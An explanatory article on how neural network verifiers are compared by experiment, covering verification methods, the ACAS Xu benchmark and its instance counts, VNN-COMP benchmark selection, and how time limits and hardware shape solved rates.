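# Comparing verifiers of piecewise-linear neural networks: solved rates, timeouts and fastest-solver counts

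## What a verifier does and why verifiers are compared by experiment

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network obeys a stated property for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates the property. Engineers want such proofs where a wrong output could do serious harm, as in the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Dozens of papers on verification appear every year, often with a new method and new test problems. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe how hard it had become for practitioners to choose among the many verifiers. Comparisons on shared sets of problems are meant to help with that choice.

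A verification problem consists of a network f, a bounded region X of inputs, and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) use this form for quite different purposes in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. For an image classifier, X may contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and Y may contain the outputs that give the photograph's label the highest score. For a controller, Y may express a hard safety rule.

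Each unit of a neural network takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. Most of the networks in these comparisons use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is then active) and turns a negative one into 0 (the unit is inactive). Once every unit's state is fixed, the network only adds values and multiplies them by constants, so it computes a single linear function. The inputs that produce a given pattern of states form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Such a network is called piecewise linear because its input space divides into polyhedra, with one linear function on each. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, preserves this structure, but smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid do not.

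### A network small enough to verify by hand

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give an example network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. Its two hidden ReLU units, a and b, receive x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ respectively. The output is y = −a − b, and the property to prove is y > −5.

If the sum s = x₁ + x₂ is positive, a equals s and b is 0, so y = −s. If s is negative, a is 0 and b equals −s, so y = s. In both cases y = −|s|. Since s lies between −4 and 4, y is never below −4, and the property holds with a margin of 1.

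The proof is short because the network is piecewise linear. The line s = 0 cuts the square of inputs into two triangles, and y is linear on each. A linear function on a triangle takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the square's four corners is enough to cover every input. The value of y is −4 at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and 0 at the other two corners.

Without that argument, sampling could not have shown that the property holds. Suppose we add a third ReLU unit with input 1000(s − 3.99) and subtract its value from the output. The unit is inactive over almost the whole square, so the network behaves as before there, but at (2, 2) the unit's value is 10 and y is −14. The inputs that break the property lie in one corner and make up about one part in 400,000 of the square. A test on 100,000 random points would miss them more than three times in four, so the unsafe network would usually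 pass, as the safe one always would. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Adversarial attacks search for a bad input far more cleverly than random sampling does, but as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not imply that the property holds.

Verifiers usually encode a property as the constraints that a counterexample would have to satisfy. In the toy problem, these are the bounds on x₁ and x₂, the equations of the network, and y ≤ −5. The property is violated if some assignment of values meets all these constraints, and proved if none can. Competition tables therefore print "sat", for satisfiable, where a property fails and "unsat" where it holds.

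### Soundness, completeness and the outcomes of a run

A run can end in five ways. The verifier may report that the property is proved, or that it is violated, ideally with a counterexample. It may stop before the time limit and report "unknown". It may reach the time limit without an answer. Or it may crash, for instance because it runs out of memory or the network contains a type of layer it does not support.

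A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it would reach a definite answer on every instance. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead call a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every true property. A plain search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is unsound, but they note that it meets this definition. SobolBox, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, works similarly. It samples and optimises over the inputs to estimate the range of outputs, and reports "unsat" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

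Every comparison has a time limit, so completeness matters less than its name suggests. A complete verifier can time out on every hard instance, while an incomplete one answers the easy instances in seconds and leaves the rest unsolved. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in 2026, is incomplete. It tries an attack, then computes bounds on the output, and returns "unknown" if neither gives an answer.

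Even a sound verifier's proofs concern a network computed in exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, so the order of its additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this difference, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly.

### The main families of verifier

Satisfiability-based search looks for a counterexample by trying to satisfy the logical constraints that define one. The best-known early tool is Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one by one, starting with the linear ones. When a ReLU constraint keeps breaking, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.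 With n units, splitting can produce 2ⁿ subproblems in the worst case, though Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the units on their aircraft networks.

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU unit an extra variable that can only be 0 or 1. Linear constraints force the unit's output to be 0 when the variable is 0, and to equal the unit's input when it is 1. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi then solves the resulting problem. The encoding needs a lower and an upper bound on each unit's input beforehand. In Bunel and colleagues' tests on the deeper aircraft networks, crude bounds made the optimiser much slower.

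Branch and bound starts from such bounds. The simplest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. In the toy network, the input to each hidden unit lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and y is at least −8. This bound is below the threshold of −5, so the verifier branches. Cutting the square in half along x₁ raises the bound to −6 on each half. Cutting each half along x₂ raises it to −4 on all four quarters, so none can contain a counterexample, which completes the proof.

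A tighter bound can make branching unnecessary. Interval arithmetic allows a and b to both equal 4, although no input makes both large at once. The tool Planet uses a linear relaxation that keeps the connection between a and b. For a unit whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the relaxation limits the output to at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Here, a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. These limits add up to 4 for every s, which proves y ≥ −4 without branching. Current tools such as α,β-CROWN propagate linear bounds of this general kind through large networks on graphics processors, and branch where the bounds are still too loose.

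Reachable-set methods compute a set that contains every output the network can produce and check whether it fits inside Y. For the toy network, the exact set is the interval from −4 to 0. In larger networks the exact set can break into many pieces, so tools often use a simpler shape that encloses it, such as a box or a zonotope (a symmetric polytope made by stretching and projecting a cube). If the enclosing shape extends outside Y, the tool has to refine it or stop without an answer. NNV and CORA take this approach.

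The families of verifiers overlap. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as a search that uses fast, incomplete bounds and splits the problem whenever they produce a false alarm. Bunel and colleagues had already shown that Reluplex and Planet fit the same scheme, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the point to current satisfiability-based and GPU-based tools. Many programs also mix methods. α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks, and NNV looks for counterexamples by simulation before it computes any sets. A comparison therefore ranks particular programs with particular settings and doesn't establish which family is better.

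### Why theory does not rank the tools

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" quickly if given the right hint. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues stated the result for ReLU networks in 2017, but their proof had gaps. One was that they used an input as the hint without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, using the state of each unit, active or inactive, as the hint. Once those states are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

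Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-complete with one hidden layer and one output, so it is hard even for shallow networks. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, but this helps little in practice when the limit has to be in the hundreds.

Some papers go further and give lower bounds on the running time. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the naive method of listing every linear piece of the network is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n units per hidden layer, the number of pieces can grow in proportion to n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time, in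 October 2026. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many other lower bounds survive in slightly weaker form under an older conjecture. The new algorithms are also unlikely to make verifiers faster, since algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

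NP-completeness means that, unless P = NP, no complete verifier is fast on every instance. This is true of the best and worst tools alike, so it doesn't help someone choose between two verifiers. On the instances people care about, speed depends on a trade-off between the time spent on each subproblem and the number of subproblems. In Bunel and colleagues' measurements, Planet spent about 1.5 milliseconds on each subproblem. Their own branch-and-bound method took about 1.8 seconds, over a thousand times as long, but it computed tighter bounds and needed far fewer subproblems. Whether tighter bounds save time overall depends on the network, the property and the code, and Bunel and colleagues concluded that a meaningful comparison has to be experimental.

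The main public experiment is VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Researchers, mostly from universities, organise it; the general chairs in 2026 were Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. It grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020, most recently in Lisbon in July 2026, where thirteen tools took part. Results are counted by instance. An instance is one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Since 2021 the networks have come as files in ONNX, a general format for trained models, and the properties in VNN-LIB, a small language of logical assertions. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, so for the toy network it would assert that each input lies between −2 and 2 and that y ≤ −5. The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar,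 and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers ended up with incompatible variants of it. Their new version adds a grammar, number types and a precise meaning for each query. In 2026 every benchmark in the competition's regular track came in both the old and new formats.

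## Choosing the problems: ACAS Xu and other benchmarks

A solved rate is the share of a list of instances that a verifier solves, so a comparison starts with choosing the list. The usual choice is ACAS Xu. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial from the French program-analysis project Frama-C, calls it the de facto benchmark for machine learning verification and attributes this to its few inputs and clear meaning.

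### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Neural networks that approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes.

The advice depends on seven quantities, five of which are inputs to the networks: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ, both measured from the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, gives ranges of 0 to 60,760 feet for the distance, −π to π radians for both angles, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft's own speed and 0 to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder's.

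The other two quantities are the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The designers chose nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained 45 networks, one for each combination of a τ value and one of the five possible previous advisories.

Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in all. The networks have about 13,000 parameters each, far fewer than others in the same competition, such as an image classifier with 138 million.

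There are two versions of the ACAS Xu networks. MathWorks points out that users of the version in the VNN-COMP repository have to shift and rescale its inputs and outputs. A property written in feet and radians needs the same conversion, or the verifier will check the wrong region.

### Ten properties and three different counts

The 2017 Reluplex paper defines ten properties for these networks. The table lists each property with the number of networks the paper tests it on and the number VNN-COMP uses.

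| Property | Situation | What must hold | Networks, 2017 | Networks, VNN-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest (worst) score | 36 | 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest (best) score | 42 | 45 |
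| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | As in property 3 | 42 | 45 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advice is strong right | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Advice is clear of conflict | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Advice is never a strong turn | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Advice is clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | 1 |
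| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Advice is strong left | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder | Advice is clear of conflict | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 171 | 186 |

In formulas, the input region X of property 3 is

One ACAS Xu problem restricts the network's inputs to 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200.

The intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. At these speeds, the two are less than a second from passing each other. If y_COC is the score for clear of conflict and the other four scores have similar names, the set of acceptable outputs is

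Y = {y : y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)}.

A counterexample is an encounter in X for which none of the four turns scores lower than clear of conflict.

In 2017 the developers tested property 2 only on networks whose previous advisory was not "clear of conflict". For properties 3 and 4, they left out the three networks with a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation, presumably because no turn may be needed there. Ladner and colleagues explain that VNN-COMP follows later work by the original authors and checks the first four properties on every network. That gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances.

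Bunel and colleagues instead counted 188, and so did Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) in the extended version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Neither paper gives a breakdown. The two success rates they quote, 79.26% and 98.40%, correspond to 149 and 185 out of 188, and no whole number out of 186 gives either figure, so 188 is not a misprint. Property 6 may account for one of the two extra problems. Its input region consists of two separate boxes, one for intruders to the left and one for intruders to the right. Their method takes a single box, so a conversion would turn the property into two problems. The other extra problem remains unexplained. Anyone who publishes a rate on "ACAS Xu" should therefore publish the list of instances with it.

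In VNN-COMP 2025, 139 of the benchmark's instances were proved and 47 were violated, so a tool that only searched for counterexamples could have solved at most 25% of them, and one that only looked for proofs at most 75%. In 2017, Reluplex had answered 166 of the original 171 instances, with 130 proved and 36 violated. If those answers are correct, the 5 instances on which it timed out and the 15 that VNN-COMP added account for the remaining 9 proofs and 11 violations. At least 6 of the 15 added instances are therefore violated, a much larger share than in the original list. Applying a property to networks it was not written for changes the mix of answers, which can favour tools that are good at finding counterexamples.

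A violation is also not always a fault in the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks in the 2017 test, but Reluplex's developers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

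### Benchmarks built to control difficulty

All 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same shape, so results on them show little about what makes an instance hard. Bunel and colleagues also ran their tools on CollisionDetection and PCAMNIST, two benchmarks that differ from ACAS Xu in useful ways.

CollisionDetection comes from the developer of Planet. Its network takes six numbers that describe the paths of two vehicles and predicts whether they will collide. The 500 properties are by-products of a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same. The search closes in on the size at which the prediction changes, so some of the properties lie extremely close to that point. The network is small enough for most tools to solve everything in about ten seconds, so the benchmark tests accuracy more than speed. The optimiser Gurobi returned several false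 counterexamples when given a direct encoding of the problem.

Bunel and colleagues built PCAMNIST to vary one feature at a time. They used principal component analysis to compress images of handwritten digits to a chosen number of inputs, and trained networks to tell whether the digit is odd or even. The property limits how far the score for "odd" can exceed the score for "even", so changing the limit makes the property true or false by any desired margin. The base problem has 10 inputs, 4 layers of 25 units and a margin of 1,000. The variations range from 5 to 784 inputs, from 2 to 7 layers, from 10 to 100 units per layer, and from −10,000 to 10,000 in margin, where a negative margin means the property is false.

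The toy network from the previous section, whose true minimum is −4, shows why the margin matters. With interval arithmetic, a verifier could prove y > −9 (a margin of 5) without cutting the square. It would need one round of cuts to prove y > −7 (a margin of 3) and two to prove y > −5 (a margin of 1). As the margin shrinks, the verifier has to compute tighter bounds or examine more pieces.

No method solved more than half of the PCAMNIST instances. Instances took longer as the number of inputs or the width of the layers grew, but Bunel and colleagues drew no such conclusion about depth. Instances with a large margin were easy whether the property was true or false, and those with a small margin were significantly harder. Because most methods slowed down on the same instances, Bunel and colleagues suggested that hard properties are hard whatever the solver.

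That evidence is limited. In the 2020 version, Bunel and colleagues caution against generalising from a set of only 27 networks, but the parameter values they list give 26 distinct problems on 15 networks. Each architecture has only one trained network, so the effect of a wider layer cannot be separated from chance differences in training.

Their 2020 experiments also suggest that difficulty depends on the method as well as the instance, since the method that did best on ACAS Xu was the wrong choice for two other sets of problems. They added TwinStream, a set of 81 problems on small artificial networks in which the units of a layer are highly correlated. Mixed-integer programming did best there, and methods that split the input region did worst, including the one that had done best on ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu suits input splitting unusually well because its networks have only five inputs. On convolutional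 networks for digit images, which have 784 inputs, the method that did best on ACAS Xu solved few even of the simple properties.

The digit-image sets allow difficulty to be varied without changing the network. Bunel and colleagues let each pixel change by up to ε and tested a range of ε values on each of two networks, one with 1,226 ReLU units and the other with 4,804. For a correctly classified image, robustness is generally easy to prove when ε is small, hard to decide near the value where it stops holding, and easy to refute when ε is large. The resulting instances range widely in difficulty even on the smaller network, where each linear program takes only 0.17 seconds.

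### Who chooses the instances, and what they leave out

VNN-COMP asks the community to propose benchmarks, and many proposers also write verifiers. Of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track in 2026, at least 13 came from people or teams who had also entered a tool. The α,β-CROWN team, which won the competition, proposed or co-proposed seven. Each benchmark carries equal weight in the final score, so those seven made up 29% of the available points.

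This does not show that the result was rigged. Tool developers know which problems are within reach and which are interesting, and few other people would do the work. Several of the seven benchmarks also test things that a team would be unlikely to choose for its own advantage. SoundnessBench, for example, contains hidden counterexamples meant to catch false proofs. Still, a team is likely to propose problems that its own tool can read and has a chance of solving. Recomputing the ranking without each team's own benchmarks would show whether it depends on them.

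The entrants also vote on the benchmarks. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Those with fewer votes, but at least one, go into a separately scored extended track. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025, and 24 regular and 6 extended in 2026. Before the two-track system, benchmarks could go unscored, as 4 of 14 did in 2023 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*).

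A tool scores no points on a benchmark it cannot run, so entrants have a reason to vote for familiar formats and layer types. Bright, a 2026 entrant that supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, took part in 11 benchmarks. Four of the six benchmarks in that year's extended track came only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format. The main ranking is therefore likely to favour problems that many tools already handle, which makes the comparison fairer but less useful to someone with an unusual network.

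Proposers also make selections before anyone votes. For its benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers built on the attention mechanism), the α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample or which a basic bound-propagation method could verify easily. It then drew 100 instances per network from the rest. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, it removed the instances that plain CROWN, the method its tool was developed from, could verify, but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total. The proposers of ml4acopf, a benchmark on power grids, adjusted the size of the allowed input changes and the violation thresholds until a simple attack no longer succeeded.

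Filtering out easy instances saves computing time, but it changes what a solved rate means. Suppose a basic method solves 600 of 1,000 instances. Tool A solves these and 200 others, and tool B solves these and 100 others. Their rates are 80% and 70% on the full set, but 50% and 25% once the 600 are removed. The full-set rates are more useful to someone whose problems resemble the original 1,000, while the filtered rates are better for measuring progress on hard cases.

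The filter may also treat tools unequally. Removing what CROWN can solve takes away instances on which a tool built on CROWN was sure to succeed and a rival might have failed, but it could just as well remove easy points that the rival needed. It is hard to know which tools benefit without running all of them on the discarded instances. Removing everything that an attack can break has a clearer drawback. Nearly all the remaining properties may be true, so a faulty verifier that reports "proved" too readily is unlikely to be caught. The vision transformer benchmark's proposers acknowledge this in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

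ACAS Xu was not filtered this way, since its properties describe flight situations and nobody dropped the easy ones. However, developers have had the same instances since 2017 and can tune their tools on them. For VNN-COMP benchmarks with newly drawn instances, teams choose their settings before they see the final selection.

### Saturation and attempts to remedy it

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every serious verifier solves nearly all of it. It can still expose bugs, but it no longer helps rank the good verifiers. Instances that no verifier can solve are equally useless for ranking.

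SuperSimple uses only an attack and incomplete bounds, so its results indicate how many instances are easy. In 2026 it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 46%, while α,β-CROWN solved 94%. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. In a benchmark with many violated properties, much of every tool's score may therefore come from a standard attack, and the tools differ mainly in how many true properties they prove.

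Relusplitter, from the group behind NeuralSAT, makes existing verification problems harder without changing their answers. It takes a network and a property and produces a different network that computes the same function. It targets stable units, which are either always active or always inactive over the whole input region. A verifier can handle these units with little computation because it can replace each one with a linear function and never needs to branch on it.

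A small construction shows how an equivalent network can be harder. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 2 and 6, so that the unit is always active. Now compute z in a roundabout way, as

z = 4 + max(0, z − 4) − max(0, 4 − z),

and pass the result to the original unit. The equation holds for every z, so the network's function is unchanged. However, it now contains two extra ReLU units, each of which is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. At z = 4, the linear relaxation used by Planet allows each of the new terms to be anything from 0 to 1. The verifier then knows only that the result lies between 3 and 5, where before it had the exact value. It may have to branch to recover what it lost.

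The 2026 Relusplitter benchmark has 120 instances, made from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks. Some are original and others are rewritten, with three times the time limit for the rewritten ones. An original and its rewritten version must have the same answer, so contradictory results expose an error. However, the added difficulty is artificial. A tool that simplified the network first might undo the rewriting and do very well without being any better at users' own problems. The benchmark measures how well a verifier handles awkward descriptions of problems, which matters less to most users than its performance on hard problems.

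The Challenging Certified Training benchmark draws on problems that are hard in practice. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who also wrote SuperSimple, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make robustness provable, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test properties for each network, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and the share reached 14% on one network. The benchmark contains 60 instances, ten for each network: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that timed out.

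However, the instances are spread by their difficulty for α,β-CROWN. Those on which it had timed out make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the population from which it was drawn. This would make a rival that is equally strong overall but fails on different properties look better than it is. The rival would solve some of the 18 instances on which α,β-CROWN had timed out, while the properties on which α,β-CROWN beats it would mostly be among the fast runs, from which the benchmark takes far fewer instances. The time limit adds to α,β-CROWN's handicap, because the benchmark's six-hour budget allows an average of 360 seconds per instance, well below the original cutoff. Different settings or a faster machine could offset some of this.

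To estimate how a tool would do on the full population, one can weight its results by the size of each group:

R = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + W₄r₄,

where Wᵢ is the share of all properties that fall in runtime group i and rᵢ is the share of the sampled ones that the tool solved. Ladner and colleagues give the number of timeouts for each network but not the sizes of the other three groups, so a reader cannot calculate R from their report. The estimate would be rough in any case, with only two or three samples per group and network. Choosing instances by the runtimes of several unrelated verifiers would reduce the bias at its source.

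Two further sets from 2026 test new properties based on ACAS Xu. The isomorphic set has 50 instances on 50 networks, and the monotonic set has 50 instances on 31. Both are in the extended track and exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of either set when they published their report. The names suggest that the isomorphic set compares networks that should behave identically, and that the monotonic set checks whether an output moves in a single direction as an input increases.

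If so, the verifier has to reason about two copies of a network at once. For ACAS Xu, that means 600 ReLU units instead of 300, and up to ten inputs if the copies receive different ones. In 2017, Reluplex's developers tried to prove a two-copy property, that similar inputs always produce similar outputs, but succeeded only for small networks. Such properties could make a familiar benchmark hard again without complicating the networks artificially the way Relusplitter does, but the results would not be comparable with those on the original 186 instances.

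## Setting the time limit, the machine and the tool settings

An instance includes its time limit, so two comparisons that use the same ACAS Xu networks and properties can still be different tests. Bunel and colleagues allowed two hours per property on one processor core, while VNN-COMP allows 116 seconds on a whole cloud machine. The number of instances a verifier solves depends on the time limit, the machine and who configured the verifier.

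### How a time limit produces timeouts

In branch and bound, each round of splitting can double the number of subproblems. Bunel and colleagues' own method took about 1.8 seconds per subproblem, so it could examine about 64 in 116 seconds and 4,000 in two hours. The longer limit is 62 times the shorter one, but it allows only six more rounds if every round doubles the count. A timeout therefore gives little information about how hard an instance is, because the verifier might have needed another minute or another century.

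Suppose a verifier needs tᵢ seconds to answer instance i correctly, with tᵢ infinite if it would never do so. Its solved rate on N instances at a limit of T seconds is

R(T) = (number of instances with tᵢ ≤ T) / N.

Even a slow complete verifier would reach a solved rate of 100% if the time limit T were large enough, so readers need to know the time limit to interpret a solved rate.

The limit can also determine which of two tools ranks higher. In an invented set of ten instances, tool A, which relies on incomplete bounds, solves seven within 10 seconds and never solves the other three. Tool B is slow but complete, and solves the ten in 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 90, 150, 400, 900 and 3,000 seconds.

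| Time limit | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 70% | 0% |
| 116 seconds | 70% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 70% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 70% | 100% |

The two curves meet at 150 seconds. Tool A ranks higher under VNN-COMP's limit for ACAS Xu, and tool B ranks higher under Bunel and colleagues' limit. Both rankings are correct. An engineer who checks a network after every training run might prefer A, and one who has to certify a single network before release would want B.

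The ranking of real tools also changes with the time limit. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers with a limit of one hour. On ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the GPU tool MN-BaB solved many instances faster than its rivals. But by the end of the hour it had solved 1,639 of 2,500 instances, and BaDNB had solved 2,332. On networks for handwritten digits, MN-BaB had solved more instances than α,β-CROWN at short times but fewer by the end of the hour (2,103 against 2,247).

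Extra computing time may be better spent on running a second tool than on a longer limit. On the digit networks, the CPU tool VeriNet solved 1,799 instances with a limit of one hour per instance. VeriNet and another CPU tool, nnenum, together solved 1,817 when each had half an hour per instance.

Anyone running a comparison can set the longest time limit that is practical and publish the time for every instance, so that readers can compute R(T) for any shorter limit. The result is only approximate if the tools receive the limit as input. VNN-COMP passes it to each tool along with the network and the property, and a tool can use it to determine when to switch from a fast method to a slower one. After 116 seconds, a tool given two hours may therefore have made less progress than it would have with a limit of 116 seconds.

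### Two protocols for ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues ran each method on a single core of an Intel i7-5930K, a desktop processor, with at most 20 GB of memory. The 188 problems could take up to 376 hours per method.

In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, but the limits may add up to no more than six hours, or 21,600 seconds. ACAS Xu has 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, which comes to 21,576 seconds, so one more second per instance would exceed the cap. The 116-second limit thus comes from this cap, not from what users of aircraft software need. It is short by the standards of the original verification runs, which, as Kaulen and colleagues point out, took from seconds to days and sometimes never finished.

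How much harsher the newer protocol is depends on how well a verifier uses parallel hardware. A program that runs on one core gets 62 times less time. But the largest CPU machine in the competition has 64 virtual processors, and a program that kept them all busy for 116 seconds would use 7,424 processor-seconds, slightly more than the 7,200 in Bunel and colleagues' test. (Virtual processors usually share a core in pairs, so the real equivalent is lower.)

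The six-hour budget leads to very different time limits per instance in other benchmarks. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 instances and allows 20 seconds for each, while VGGNet16 has 18 and allows 20 minutes on average. The CORA team chose a short limit for its benchmark to encourage fast verification. In TLLVerifyBench, a set of artificial networks, a script includes only as many networks as fit into the budget, so the limit also determines the list of problems. The six-hour cap is not always applied, as Ladner and colleagues list total budgets of 15 and 11.5 hours for two of the 2026 benchmarks. A solved rate pooled over the whole competition therefore combines results obtained under different time limits.

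A branch-and-bound program has to store the subproblems it has not yet examined, so it can run out of memory before it runs out of time. König allowed the CPU tools 3 GB per run and set no memory limit for the GPU tools. VNN-COMP's rules set no limit beyond the machine's own memory. GPU tools are also limited by the memory on the graphics card. The developer of Agate, a 2026 entrant, had to make it process smaller batches on benchmarks with large networks. More time would not help a run that has exhausted its memory, so a comparison should count such failures separately from timeouts.

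### What equal-cost machines equalise

VNN-COMP lets each team choose one of three machines that cost about the same to rent from Amazon Web Services.

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the eight entrants chose m5, the CPU machine, and four chose g5. In 2026, ten of the thirteen entrants chose g5. No entrant chose p3 from 2024 to 2026.

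GPUs suit branch and bound because they can bound many subproblems at once. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands simultaneously, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). A batch of 16,384 would cover the whole fourteenth round of splitting. Processing subproblems in parallel helps a lot on an instance that needs 100,000 of them, but very little on one that needs three.

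Equal cost means that every team's machine costs the same per hour at Amazon's prices. This standard suits a user who rents one machine and checks one property at a time, but it can rank the tools wrongly for someone with many properties to check. Suppose a CPU tool needs 60 seconds per instance on one processor, and a GPU tool needs 2 seconds but occupies the whole card. The GPU tool is 30 times faster on each instance. However, the m5 machine can run 64 copies of the CPU tool at once, so if the copies do not slow each other down, it finishes 64 instances a minute while the GPU machine finishes 30. König raises this problem and therefore analyses CPU and GPU tools separately as well as together. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) already included a batch-processing mode, which could reward such throughput, in its list of ideas, and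 Ladner and colleagues' report still lists it.

Equal rental prices do not ensure that a tool can use all of its hardware. In 2025 NNV moved from m5 to g5, which gave it a graphics card but half as many virtual processors. Only one of NNV's methods uses the card, and that method gives probabilistic guarantees rather than proofs. Rental prices also exclude software licences, and several entrants need commercial software such as Gurobi or MATLAB.

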